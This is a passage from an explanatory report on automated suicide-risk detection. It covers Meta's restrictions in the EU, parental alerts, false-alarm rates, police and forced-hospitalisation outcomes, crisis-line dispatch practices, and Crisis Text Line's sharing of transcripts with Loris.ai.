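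Helen Dixon, the commissioner, told The Journal that the plan was a "project that needed further thinking and analysis" and that Facebook seemed satisfied to accept that view (*'Needed further thinking'*, 2021). Others thought the delay was too harmful. Emer Higgins, a member of the Irish parliament, told Newsgroup that she supported the right to privacy but that protection, especially of children, should take priority.

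In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the tool only to find content that broke its rules, and the commission raised no significant concerns. That November Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced the result in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020). He said that in the EU the software could now make suspect posts harder to find and, when it was very confident, delete them, but it could not send them to a person for review.

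The legal difficulty was human review. Instagram's Tara Hopkins explained in the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* that regulators might consider an employee's decision about whether to send someone sources of support a "mental health assessment". Under the compromise, reviewers could still examine a post that another user had reported. If nobody had reported a despairing post, software could delete it, but no employee could read it and offer its author help.

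To show what was lost as a result, Mosseri said that in the United States, between August and October 2020, the company's software had found more than 80% of the accounts that its staff referred to local organisations and emergency services. The company would presumably miss many such cases in the EU. The figure somewhat overstates the loss, because friends might have reported some of those people a little later, and it doesn't show how many were actually in danger.

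In April 2022, after talks with the UK's health department and data protection regulator, Mosseri announced that the full process would be used in the UK, which had left the EU. The software would send posts it flagged to reviewers, who could delete them, direct the people who wrote them to organisations such as Samaritans, or call the emergency services. The EU was then the only place in the world without the full process.

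Some restrictions remained in 2024. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, found that Meta's risk report for EU regulators cited "legal restrictions" that prevented its classifiers from proactively searching for suicide and self-injury content in Facebook groups. Meta now says it can use the technology to get people timely help "in many countries", but does not list them.

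### Instagram's alerts to parents

In 2026 Meta began to send a different kind of alert, based on what teenagers search for. Meta announced in February, in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), that Instagram would notify a parent if their child repeatedly tried within a short time to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. The terms include "suicide" itself, phrases that promote it and phrases suggesting that the teenager wants to hurt themselves. Instagram already blocked such searches and showed helplines instead.

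Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive the alerts, which arrive by email, text message or WhatsApp as well as in the app. Each alert explains what has happened and offers expert advice on how to talk about it. Meta told parents and teenagers about the alerts in advance, whereas Samaritans gave no advance notice to the people Radar scanned. Teenagers who know about the alerts may search somewhere else.

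Meta said it had analysed search behaviour and consulted its suicide and self-harm advisers before choosing a threshold of "a few searches". It accepted that some parents would receive an alert without real cause for concern, but did not want to send so many that parents stopped paying attention. In the announcement, Meta did not give the exact number of searches, estimate the false positive rate or mention human review. By contrast, it later promised to check every flagged chat by hand before alerting parents about conversations with Meta AI.

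Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center called the alerts "a meaningful step forward". They can reach a family before a teenager has posted anything, and a false alarm leads to a conversation at home instead of a police visit. That conversation may be frightening for a teenager whose parents are part of the problem. A search is also a weaker sign of risk than a post, since people sometimes look up suicide when they are worried about a friend.

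Ortutay (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for terms* that the announcement came during two trials over whether Meta's platforms harmed children. The same month, the Knight-Georgetown Institute reported significant gaps between how Meta and TikTok described their protections to EU regulators and how well those protections worked, according to internal documents from American lawsuits. That finding concerned earlier safety measures, but it is a reason to ask Meta for results from the parent notifications.

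Meta's alerts to parents about teenagers' self-harm searches began in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada, then reached the EU, Brazil and India in May and supervising parents everywhere by August. EU families received these warnings about private searches after years in which Meta's software could not refer a suicidal post there to a reviewer. By late October the feature covered Facebook and Meta AI as well as Instagram, according to ABC15's *Meta now alerts parents when teens search for self-harm content* (2026).

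## Does detecting risk and sending help save lives?

No controlled study appears to have shown that scanning people's posts or chats and sending responders to those who seem to be in danger reduces deaths. Police have reached some people in time because Facebook called them, but American police have also shot people during wellness checks. Weighing the benefits against the harms has to start with estimating how many alerts are false, because even accurate software mostly raises false alarms.

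### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that software scans 1,000,000 posts, and that 100 of them come from people in imminent danger. The software catches 90% of those 100 posts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which produces 90 true positives and 9,999 false positives. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged posts come from people in imminent danger, so the positive predictive value is 0.9%.

Human review raises the positive predictive value considerably. If reviewers keep 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 500 false ones remain, for a value of about 14%. About six in seven people the reviewers treat as emergencies are still not in imminent danger. Of the 100 people who are in danger, 19 get no help, because the software missed 10 and the reviewers dismissed 9.

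These numbers are illustrative, since Facebook has not published its own. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the example | Correct alarms before review | Correct alarms after review |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 14% |
| The software catches all 100 posts | 1.0% | 15% |
| The software wrongly flags 0.1% of other posts | 8.3% | 62% |
| 1,000 posts in the million show imminent danger | 8.3% | 62% |
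| Only 10 posts in the million show imminent danger | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| Reviewers keep only 1% of the false alarms | 0.9% | 45% |

Detecting more of the people in danger barely changes the share of alarms that are correct. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, as does scanning a group where danger is more common, such as people contacting a crisis line rather than social network users.

The software's mistakes are also harder for reviewers to spot than the example assumes, because reviewers read the same words that misled the software, and people misread posts too. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how Alicia Raimundo posted rock lyrics on Facebook while staying in New York. An acquaintance flagged the post as suicidal, and police came to her hotel room, took away sharp objects and stayed for two hours. Raimundo had attempted suicide years before, but she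 was not struggling that day.

### How well software predicts suicide

The imaginary software is far better than the typical algorithm that researchers have built to predict suicide. They can be compared by their positive likelihood ratio, the share of true cases that the software flags divided by the share of other people it flags by mistake. The imaginary software's ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Spittal, Guo and colleagues combined 53 studies, covering 35 million records, in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) and found average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9.

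In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. In the review's estimate, about 6% of people flagged for suicide later died by suicide, and about 17% of those flagged for self-harm later harmed themselves. These were mostly patients, who have a higher suicide rate than the general public. In the general public, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, about 0.1% of the people flagged by an algorithm with a positive likelihood ratio of 10 would die by suicide within a year.

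Individual studies can report much better figures because of who is in their samples. One Turkish study in the review compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers. Those who had attempted suicide made up 45% of its sample of 218, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. An American study of mental health outpatients, with a sample of about 3.6 million, had a better likelihood ratio (11.0 against 6.2), but only 0.3% of its flags were correct because very few of the patients died by suicide in the 90 days it covered.

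Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who should get intensive treatment, and were no better than older questionnaires. They judged only three of the 53 studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias. They recommended that hospitals assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm and offer them proven follow-up care.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues were more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025). Of the 167 models they reviewed, only 14 had been tested on new groups of people, but five of those had performed well. In such tests, about 81% of the time, the typical model gave a higher score to a person who later self-harmed or died by suicide than to one who did not. The reviewers argued that clinicians already ration scarce care by personal judgement, and that a well-tested model could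 make those decisions more consistent and transparent.

Much of the disagreement is about how risk scores should be used. A model can rank patients well even if most of those it ranks highest do not die by suicide. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. That could be a good reason to offer those patients an extra appointment, but not to detain them. Seyedsalehi and colleagues left out studies of whether using a model improved patients' care, so their more hopeful findings about accuracy don't show whether the models save lives.

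### Recognising risk in what people write

Both reviews drew mainly on health records, which can't help with people who never see a clinician. *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which more than two-thirds of people who died by suicide had had no contact with mental health care in the previous year. This is a strong reason to look at what people write elsewhere.

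Blum and colleagues found that suicidal writing on a Dutch help forum for 12- to 18-year-olds was much easier to recognise than to predict. One model found 91% of the posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 92% of the posts it flagged were correct. A second model used only what users had written or replied to before any such post to predict who would go on to write one. It found 71% of those users, but only 10% of its flags were correct, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

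Assessing suicide risk is easier still when the person is already talking to a helpline, because they have come to discuss a problem and a counsellor can ask about suicide directly. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues trained and tested a model on 1,348 chats between young people and krisenchat, a German crisis service. Three trained raters sorted the chats into those with no suicidal content, those with suicidal thoughts, and those with advanced signs, such as a plan or preparations. On the 337 chats held back for testing, the model recognised non-suicidal chats almost perfectly. It identified 72% of the advanced cases, and 69% of the chats it labelled advanced were labelled correctly.

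That 69% would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had repeated some of the test chats to make the three groups the same size, and advanced cases are much rarer on a real helpline. By these figures, the model wrongly labelled about 16% of the other chats as advanced. If one chat in 20 were advanced, only about 19% of the model's "advanced" labels would be correct. The researchers said the model needed adjusting before anyone used it with clients.

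The model was weakest at distinguishing suicidal thoughts from a plan to act, the judgement on which a decision to send responders depends. The model trained on chats from Sahar, the Israeli crisis service, was similarly weak at detecting imminent danger.

Blum and colleagues accepted many false alarms because they thought missing a young person at risk was much worse than checking on one who was safe. False alarms are easier to accept when the check is a kind message from a moderator than when it is a visit from armed police.

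### What happens when police answer the alarm

Ward, Fix and colleagues used public records to identify 2,454 people whom American police shot and injured between 2015 and 2020 in encounters that involved mental illness or substance use (*Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, 2025). Two-thirds of them died. The police were responding to a suicidal or behavioural crisis in 563 cases and had come for a wellbeing check in another 91, which together is about 109 people a year. A clinician or other civilian responder was present at only 1% of the shootings.

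In 81% of cases, the records described violence or threats towards someone else, although 10% of those shot had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. The study counted shootings, not visits, so it can't show how likely a wellness check is to end in a shooting. It also can't show how many of the visits began with a company's software.

Shootings are the least common kind of force police use. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) found that in 16 American cities, for every person who died in an encounter with police during a mental health crisis, officers used non-fatal force, such as beatings or Taser shocks, against 78 others. Police used force against Black people, especially Black men, far out of proportion to their share of the cities' populations. A company that calls the police about a Black user may therefore be putting that person at greater risk than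 it would a white user who wrote an identical post.

People who have been through such visits describe very different experiences. In interviews for *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one participant recalled officers who jumped on, beat and handcuffed them without asking any questions, and two others who "just spoke to me and treated me like a person". *Service users’ perspectives on acute, outreach and outpatient psychiatric crisis interventions*, based on interviews with 25 people in Bremen, Germany, reports that calm, clear explanations and a say in decisions helped, while confrontation and a lack of information caused distress. A reviewer at a social network cannot control how responders treat the person once the call has gone through.

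### Forced assessment and hospital care

The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) describes an Ohio woman who posted that she was walking home and intended to kill herself when she got there. Facebook called the police, and the officer who took the call quickly found her. She told police she was not suicidal, but the officer said she must go to hospital either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there himself.

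Critics cite this case as an example of harm, and forcing someone who says she is safe to go to hospital is a serious step. But this was not an obvious software error, because her post had stated an intention, a place and a time, and people in danger sometimes deny it. It is unclear from the police report whether she was at risk.

Hospital care can keep a person safe through a short crisis and start treatment, but they can also lose a job, a home or their trust in doctors as a result. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy tried to measure the net effect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and summarised their results in Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025). When someone arrives at an emergency department for an involuntary assessment, the next available doctor decides whether to hospitalise them, so which doctor they see is largely a matter of chance. Some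 doctors hospitalise about 64% of the patients they assess and others about 93%. Comparing these doctors' patients shows how hospitalisation affects people whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not, about 43% of those assessed.

For these judgement-call patients, forced hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or drug overdose within three months, raising it by 1.0 percentage point from a baseline of 1.1%. It also raised the chance of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 3.3%. Patients' earnings fell, more of them began to use homeless shelters, and they were not significantly more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care afterwards.

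The writer Freddie deBoer disputes two assumptions the method relies on in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. The first is that chance decides which doctor a patient sees. The second is that doctors affect patients' outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise. If stricter doctors also treated patients worse in other ways, the study would wrongly attribute the harm to the hospital stay. Emanuel and her co-authors acknowledge that they studied a single county and that effects probably differ elsewhere.

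Even if the study is right, it does not show that forced care harms people in the clearest danger, because nearly every doctor would have hospitalised them. It also describes only people who had already reached an emergency department. But if police bring someone in because of a post and that person calmly denies being suicidal, doctors could easily disagree about whether to hospitalise them.

### How often crisis lines send responders without consent

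988's policy allows counsellors to call emergency services only as a last resort, when the person can't or won't act to stay safe or an attempt is already under way. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, analysed the network's own figures for its administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health. Between the 2020 and 2023 financial years, the reporting centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls (38,759 of nearly 2 million).

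That figure includes people who agreed to the visit. Centres recorded 16,402 dispatches as involuntary, about one for every 120 calls and about 25% of the calls that counsellors judged to involve imminent risk. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 15.8 million calls since 988's launch in July 2022. If the same rate had held throughout, centres would have sent responders without consent roughly 130,000 times.

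The data are rough because only some centres reported, and they reported rescues and imminent-risk calls separately, so the categories may overlap. Dispatch rates also varied widely: in a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. The gap may partly reflect differences between callers, but it also suggests that whether responders were sent depended partly on which centre answered.

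When a worried friend or relative called about someone else, centres sent help without the person's consent more often than with it, the reverse of the usual pattern. A social network's reviewer is in a similar position to that caller, since neither has the person on the line.

Drapeau's figures don't show how many people met police officers because, as CBS News noted, the data did not separate police from paramedics or other responders. Counsellors can't trace a caller's exact location themselves, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try.

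### Does fear of a visit keep people silent?

In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by the Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, which Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail. These fears are out of proportion to how often centres send anyone, though a person who is thinking of suicide is much more likely than the average caller to get a visit.

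People may be afraid and call anyway, so fear alone doesn't prove that they stay silent. Callers' accounts come mostly from critics of the system. Mad in America, a publication that campaigns against coercive psychiatry, has collected stories from 988 callers who felt misled and betrayed after responders arrived uninvited. Some reported forced stripping, long detention or involuntary treatment. In *The Problem With 988* (2024), the peer-run hotline Trans Lifeline accused 988 of making such interventions routine while hiding information about them, and called for an end to interventions without the caller's consent. Both sources drew on people with bad experiences, so they can show what goes wrong but not how often.

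The effect would be hard to measure, because people who decide not to speak leave no record, but it could matter a great deal. In the worked example, the software and reviewers together found 81 of the 100 people in danger. If 20 of the 100 stopped posting because they feared the police, the same system would find about 65. The 20 would also lose help from friends who might have answered their posts. Some Twitter users locked their accounts because of Radar, which suggests that some people do react this way, but nobody has established how many.

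Staying silent makes more sense where the law punishes suicide attempts, as Singapore's did when Marks raised the issue. A person at risk in such a country would also have good reason to lie to officers who came to check on them. Companies can alert police from the other side of the world. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a reported case from 2018, in which a 21-year-old in Maharashtra, India, posted a suicide note. A Facebook employee in Texas contacted the police there, and officers went to the man's home. Meta's count of referrals for 2025 doesn't show how many went to police in countries that prosecute people for attempting suicide.

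### The rescues and the case for acting

In May 2018, a man in Rock Hill, South Carolina, livestreamed a suicide attempt. Two people called the police but could not say where he was. The New York Times reported that a Facebook employee then described the trees and a street sign in the video and gave the police the location of the man's phone. Officers found him and took him to hospital. Without Facebook's help, they probably would not have found him so quickly.

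In the newspaper's other two cases, Facebook's alert came too late to affect the outcome. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, in 2017, a neighbouring police force raised the alarm just before 5:16 a.m., but the man had no pulse by the time officers reached him. Facebook called at 6:09. In Macon, Georgia, Facebook called after officers had found the teenager, who survived.

Too much caution about sending help can also lead to deaths. Researchers who listened to calls to American crisis lines in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was already in progress, and the centres sent emergency services on only six of them. In ten, the counsellor made no attempt to start a rescue. According to Drapeau, these findings led the national network to write its guidelines on imminent risk. If responders could never act without consent, some people would die who might later have been glad of the help.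 Suicidal crises can be brief, so getting someone through a single night may be enough to save their life.

The ratio of false alarms to true ones can help decide what response an alarm justifies. In the worked example, there were about six false alarms for each true one after human review. A response is worth making if it helps the person in danger more than it harms the other six. Showing a helpline number easily meets that standard because it does the six almost no harm, and some of them may be unhappy enough to use it. A police visit might also meet it if visits often prevented deaths and rarely went badly. Finding out whether they do requires following up on what happens after the visits, which Facebook chose not to do.

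Facebook's spokeswoman, Emily Cain, defended its programme by saying the company had decided to "err on the side of providing people who need help with resources". That is a good argument for offering resources on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify sending the police on the same evidence.

### Monitoring in schools

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. In 2023 the research organisation RAND reported that school staff it interviewed believed the alerts had helped them find at-risk pupils they would otherwise have missed. But RAND found little evidence on how accurate the software was or whether it prevented harm.

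The monitoring company Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district, according to a 2025 Associated Press analysis of district data. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework. The flags covered every kind of danger, so the positive predictive value for suicide alone cannot be calculated from these figures. Schools have one advantage over Facebook, because a counsellor who knows the pupil can follow up an alert with a conversation.

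### What is known about deaths

The closest thing to a test of detection comes from health care. The US Department of Veterans Affairs scans veterans' medical records for signs of high risk and offers those it identifies appointments and other services. The New York Times reported in 2018 that preliminary findings showed fewer deaths among veterans in the programme than among those outside it. The comparison counted deaths from any cause, not only suicide, and veterans who accept care may differ from those who don't. The department was also offering treatment to its own patients, which is very different from sending police to a stranger.

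The evidence for crisis lines is stronger. KFF cites a study that found about 11% fewer suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 in the years after 988 began than researchers would have expected without it. The estimate depends on how accurate that expectation is, and states were expanding other crisis services over the same period. If 988 did save those lives, it probably did so mainly by giving people someone to talk to, since about 98% of calls end without anyone sending emergency services.

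## How did Crisis Text Line conversations reach a customer-service company?

Crisis Text Line licensed de-identified transcripts of its conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company founded by the charity's chief executive and partly owned by the charity. Loris used the transcripts to develop software that helps companies talk to their customers. The licence began in January 2018, and the charity ended it on 31 January 2022, three days after the news site Politico reported on it.

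The charity first stored conversations because the service could not run without them. It then used them to train volunteers, decide whom to answer first and support academic research, before it granted the licence. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of the board, supported every step. Most of what outsiders know about the board's reasoning comes from her *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), published the day after the sharing ended. It is one director's defence of her own votes, though she is unusually frank about her doubts.

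### Storage, training and the queue

Someone who texts a crisis line at midnight may not reply until morning, when a different counsellor is on shift. The charity therefore had to keep messages so that the next counsellor could take over the conversation. The board also decided to let texters delete their data with a code word. Counsellors learned to explain this option to anyone who asked. The terms of service explained it too, but boyd assumed that nobody in crisis would read them.

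Supervisors read conversations to help counsellors as they worked and to give them feedback afterwards. The charity then began to build its training course from past conversations, so that new volunteers could learn from experienced ones. This use went beyond caring for the texter, but boyd decided that it was ethical without the texter's explicit consent and that "to not do this would be unethical", because better-trained counsellors would help the next person more.

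Crisis Text Line next used the data for triage. When more people texted than counsellors could answer, software scored the opening messages and moved the people who seemed to be in most danger up the queue. boyd struggled with this for years. She concluded that the charity had a duty to keep improving the software with past texters' data because minutes matter when a suicide attempt is under way, even though answering people in order might look fairer.

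Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes the software as a group of neural networks trained on conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide" in a survey afterwards. By then the charity held 65 million messages. It reported that the software identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and that counsellors could answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. It gave the example of a night in December 2017 when a viral Instagram post brought record demand and one person's first message described a suicide attempt in progress. The software put them at the front of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found them within the hour.

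These are the charity's own figures, and the 86% is only the share of people at severe imminent risk whom the software identified. If 1,000 people text on a busy night and 50 of them are at that level of risk, the software finds 43, and the other seven wait their turn. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of the remaining 950, it moves 138 people to the front of the queue, and 31% of them are at severe imminent risk. A false positive here only makes someone else wait a little longer for a counsellor, so triage is one of the easier uses of suicide-risk detection to defend.

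The software could still be unfair. In January 2022 the charity said it helped give people equitable service "across demographics". A few days later, boyd wrote that the signals in opening messages could be biased. Neither the charity nor boyd gave results for different groups of texters. The charity was still quoting the 86% figure, although its collection had grown to more than 200 million messages.

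The software inferred more than suicide risk. Nancy Lublin, the charity's co-founder and chief executive, told a TED audience in 2015 that some combinations of words were a "99 percent match" for substance abuse, and that others showed a texter was questioning whether they were gay. The counsellor would then see a suggested question or a list of nearby drug clinics. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Gunther Eysenbach, 2025) quotes the talk as an example of how the charity used its data internally.

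The board did refuse one proposal. When a meeting discussed whether software should conduct some of the conversations itself, boyd's answer was "Absolutely not".

### Opening the conversations to researchers

Academics began asking for access to Crisis Text Line's data early on. boyd had generally opposed research on private data that companies had collected without their users' consent, and had criticised some of Facebook's experiments. She made an exception for Crisis Text Line because it lacked the staff to answer its own questions and what it learned could help other mental health services. Bob Filbin, its chief data scientist, made a similar case in Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say*. He said his team was small and technical, and he wanted researchers who knew about health.

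boyd didn't think that texters had agreed to become research subjects. "A ToS is not consent", she wrote, referring to terms of service. She relied instead on the benefit to later texters and on strict limits on what researchers could do.

Crisis Text Line placed substantial limits on academic researchers' use of its data. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes an 18-month pilot that cost about $900,000, with funding from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. A data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions helped write the rules and reviewed proposals. Each research team also needed approval from its university's institutional review board, a panel that checks research on people. Crisis Text Line removed names, addresses and other identifying details, made others (such as the name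 of a university) less specific, and gave each team only the data it needed. Researchers worked on a remote computer that prevented them from copying or exporting the text.

More than 100 teams applied and the charity accepted 20. It barred projects that served for-profit ventures or planned to make money from their results. In February 2016, its website had a page of questions and answers for researchers. There the charity answered a question about selling the data with "Nope. Heck no." and promised that it would "NEVER" share data for commercial use.

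### How the promise gave way to a licence

Timothy Reierson, who volunteered as a counsellor from April 2020 to August 2021, pieced together what happened to that promise from archived web pages, public records and emails. Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*, gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | The research page promises no commercial use, "Never ever ever" |
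| By 29 July 2017 | The page redirects to one about the charity's "data philosophy", without the promise |
| 3 August 2017 | The charity tells its ethics committee that the open research programme will close on 30 September |
| 16 November 2017 | Loris.ai comes into existence as a for-profit company |
| 10 January 2018 | Loris receives a licence to use the charity's de-identified transcripts |
| March 2018 | Loris launches its website and offers a test version of its software |
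| January 2019 | Pisani and colleagues publish their article about the research pilot |

The promise disappeared less than four months before Loris was created. The timing doesn't prove that the charity dropped the promise to make way for the company. The charity was closing the research programme, which had cost more than expected, and no longer needed a page of instructions for applicants. But the promise also protected the people whose words were in the data, and closing the programme was no reason to withdraw it. Reierson has called for the charity to release the documents that would show when the commercial plan began.

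Lublin brought the idea for Loris to the board. Volunteers had told the directors that their training helped them at work and in their personal relationships, and corporate personnel departments could afford to pay for something similar. The charity also needed money. Its income was $2.6 million in 2017, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* (2022), compared with $49 million in 2020. Large technology companies were sending people in crisis to the service but contributing little towards the cost.

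The board turned down other ways of raising money. It could have billed health insurers, but many texters had no insurance, and boyd believed the insurers' real interest was the data. Other organisations offered to buy the data, and the board refused. It also decided that running a paid training business would distract the charity from its main work, so it let Lublin start a separate company.

Some directors supported Loris because dividends or a sale of the charity's shares could pay for crisis work. boyd voted for it because she hoped that if more people learned counsellors' skills, fewer would need a crisis line. She wrote that the board rejected any plan that gave Loris full access to the charity's systems, and modelled the agreement on the one it used for researchers. Loris would get controlled access to de-identified data and could use it only to build models for training people in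 ways that would improve mental health more widely.

Loris said on its first website that it would use the charity's "large sentiment-rich data corpus" to make customer-service software. According to VICE's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*, Lublin described one product in a talk at Google as a "Grammarly for emotion", referring to the program that corrects people's writing. On its website, the company told customers that its software would improve both their empathy and their profits, and it quoted an endorsement from the taxi firm Lyft.

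boyd had justified the earlier uses by the help that one texter's words could give to another. That reasoning is hard to extend to Loris, whose customers were companies dealing with complaints. Texters could benefit only indirectly, if Loris made money for the charity or if better-mannered customer service somehow left fewer people in crisis. The agreement did borrow the technical safeguards of the research programme, by boyd's account, but the outside members of the ethics committee never had a chance to consider whether the purpose was acceptable.

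### Who ran Loris and who stood to gain

Lublin was chief executive of both organisations for at least a year and a half, according to Silicon Republic's summary of Politico's reporting. Politico found that the charity owned part of Loris, and that Loris had promised it a share of revenue in return for the data. The charity also had the right to a seat on the company's board. Loris disclosed the shareholding on its website, in a line quoted by The Hedgehog Review (2022): "Crisis Text Line is a Loris shareholder."

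Reierson argued that the leaders of the two organisations "made deals with themselves which they benefited from". According to boyd, the charity's board debated the plan, pushed back on parts of it and approved it, which complicates Reierson's claim. Still, the same person led both the charity and the company that wanted its texts, which gave the board a strong reason to ask its own ethics committee for advice.

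In June 2020, employees raised serious concerns with the board about how the charity was run. boyd became chair, and the charity changed its leadership. Data handling was among the employees' concerns, though not the main one, and the board commissioned audits of privacy and security, data governance, and ethics and bias. The board froze the Loris agreement but put off deciding its future until a new chief executive was in place in 2022. boyd says she deliberately prioritized staff concerns. According to the charity, Loris had already stopped accessing data at the beginning of 2020, although the agreement was still in force two years later.

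### Three days in January 2022

Reierson had tried to change the policy as a volunteer, but the charity dismissed him in August 2021. Its general counsel told Politico that he had broken the code of conduct. Reierson denied this in Audacy's *Former Crisis Text Line employee discusses controversy*. He said he was dismissed for sharing a paper about his concerns. That November he published an open letter criticising the article by Pisani and colleagues.

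Politico published its investigation on 28 January 2022. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Politico that, unlike using the texts to help other people, commercialising them "just seems like a real ethical line for a nonprofit to cross". Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* repeated the remark and reported that several experts doubted whether texters knew about the arrangement.

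One of the charity's two defences was that texters had consented, because they had to accept terms permitting the sharing before they reached a counsellor. But boyd, who had chaired the board, did not regard accepting terms of service as consent.

Crisis Text Line also said that the data no longer identified anyone. In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, the charity explained that its software removed names, addresses, city names, postcodes, phone numbers, email addresses and social media handles, and that it deliberately removed more than necessary. It said that Loris was the only for-profit partner to which it had ever given such data.

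The details in a message like Nora's could still have identified its writer, but many of the charity's critics had a different main concern. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asked readers whether they would keep texting the line if they were told that the conversation would help a subsidiary build a customer-support tool.

The charity also cited two outside endorsements, but neither covered Loris. One was from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, which had called the charity "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) replied that the phrase came from a 2018 letter supporting the charity's request to regulators for access to phone locations in emergencies. EPIC had based its praise on a conversation about sharing data with academics, had not tested the scrubbing software and had not been told about Loris. It called the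 charity's use of the letter "wrong" and said that no scrubbing technique or terms of service could make the commercial arrangement ethical.

The other endorsement was the article by Pisani and colleagues. The charity tweeted that leading academics had spent 18 months evaluating its practices and had found that they yielded principles for ethical data sharing. In fact, 18 months was the length of the pilot, which the charity had evaluated itself, and several of the article's authors had worked for the charity. The article also covered only non-commercial research.

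On 31 January Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone services, wrote to the charity asking it to end the arrangement. That evening Crisis Text Line announced that it had done so. It told supporters it understood that they did not want it to share data with Loris, and added a plain summary to the top of its terms. The next day boyd wrote that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data, and that she would not have voted for Loris had she known what she knew now.

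### The article that left Loris out

The article by Pisani and colleagues had been influential before the scandal. A yearbook of medical informatics selected it as one of the best papers of 2019. The article presented the charity's programme as a template for technology companies that wanted to share data with academics. It did not mention Loris, although the company was more than a year old when the article appeared.

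According to the article, the charity had considered setting up a separate company to share data but "opted not to pursue the spin-off company structure". Reierson contrasted this with the existence of Loris, a spin-off with a data licence. The company described in the article would have managed researchers' access, perhaps for a fee, whereas Loris used the data for its own products. The sentence may therefore have been accurate, but a reader would have believed that the charity had decided against creating a company around its data.

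Reierson also complained about affiliations. The article identified only two of its 13 authors, Filbin and Shairi Turner, as Crisis Text Line staff. A third, Nitya Kanuri, had managed the pilot as an employee. Anthony Pisani and Madelyn Gould sat on the charity's clinical advisory board, and seven more authors belonged to the data ethics committee. Reierson thought these ties could have biased the article's favourable view of the charity.

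He also pointed out that the transcripts contained volunteers' words as well as texters', and said he knew of no point when volunteers had given informed consent to research. Some texters were children, for whom research rules are stricter, and he said the article barely addressed this. He also argued that the charity had apparently misled university review boards, which had approved studies on the understanding that there would be no commercial use. Supporting that last charge would require evidence that the charity was already planning Loris when the boards gave their approval, and the known dates don't establish this.

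The Journal of Medical Internet Research, which had published the article, issued a *Correction* (2024) that December. It found no attempt to deceive, partly because an appendix had listed the members of the ethics committee, but agreed that the authors should have declared their roles more fully. Filbin and Turner acknowledged that they had known about the Loris licence when the article was submitted. The authors reported that no other author had known and that none of them had a financial stake in the company.

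Filbin, who chaired the data ethics committee, knew that the charity had licensed its data commercially when the committee's outside advisers put their names to an article that presented the charity's practices as a model. One adviser, the emergency physician Megan Ranney, said in February 2022 that the charity had not told the committee about its role in creating Loris. The committee did most of its work before Loris existed, so the charity may not have thought to consult it, but there was plenty of time to do so before the article came out.

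On 22 January 2025 the journal published three replies to Reierson.

In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) called the criticism of Loris outside the scope of their article and "anachronistic", because the company began after the pilot. They accepted that the terms of service could have been simpler but stood by their guidelines, which required a university review board to examine every study. They also argued that unpaid advisory work for a non-profit was not a conflict of interest. The editors disagreed in a note they inserted into the middle of the reply.

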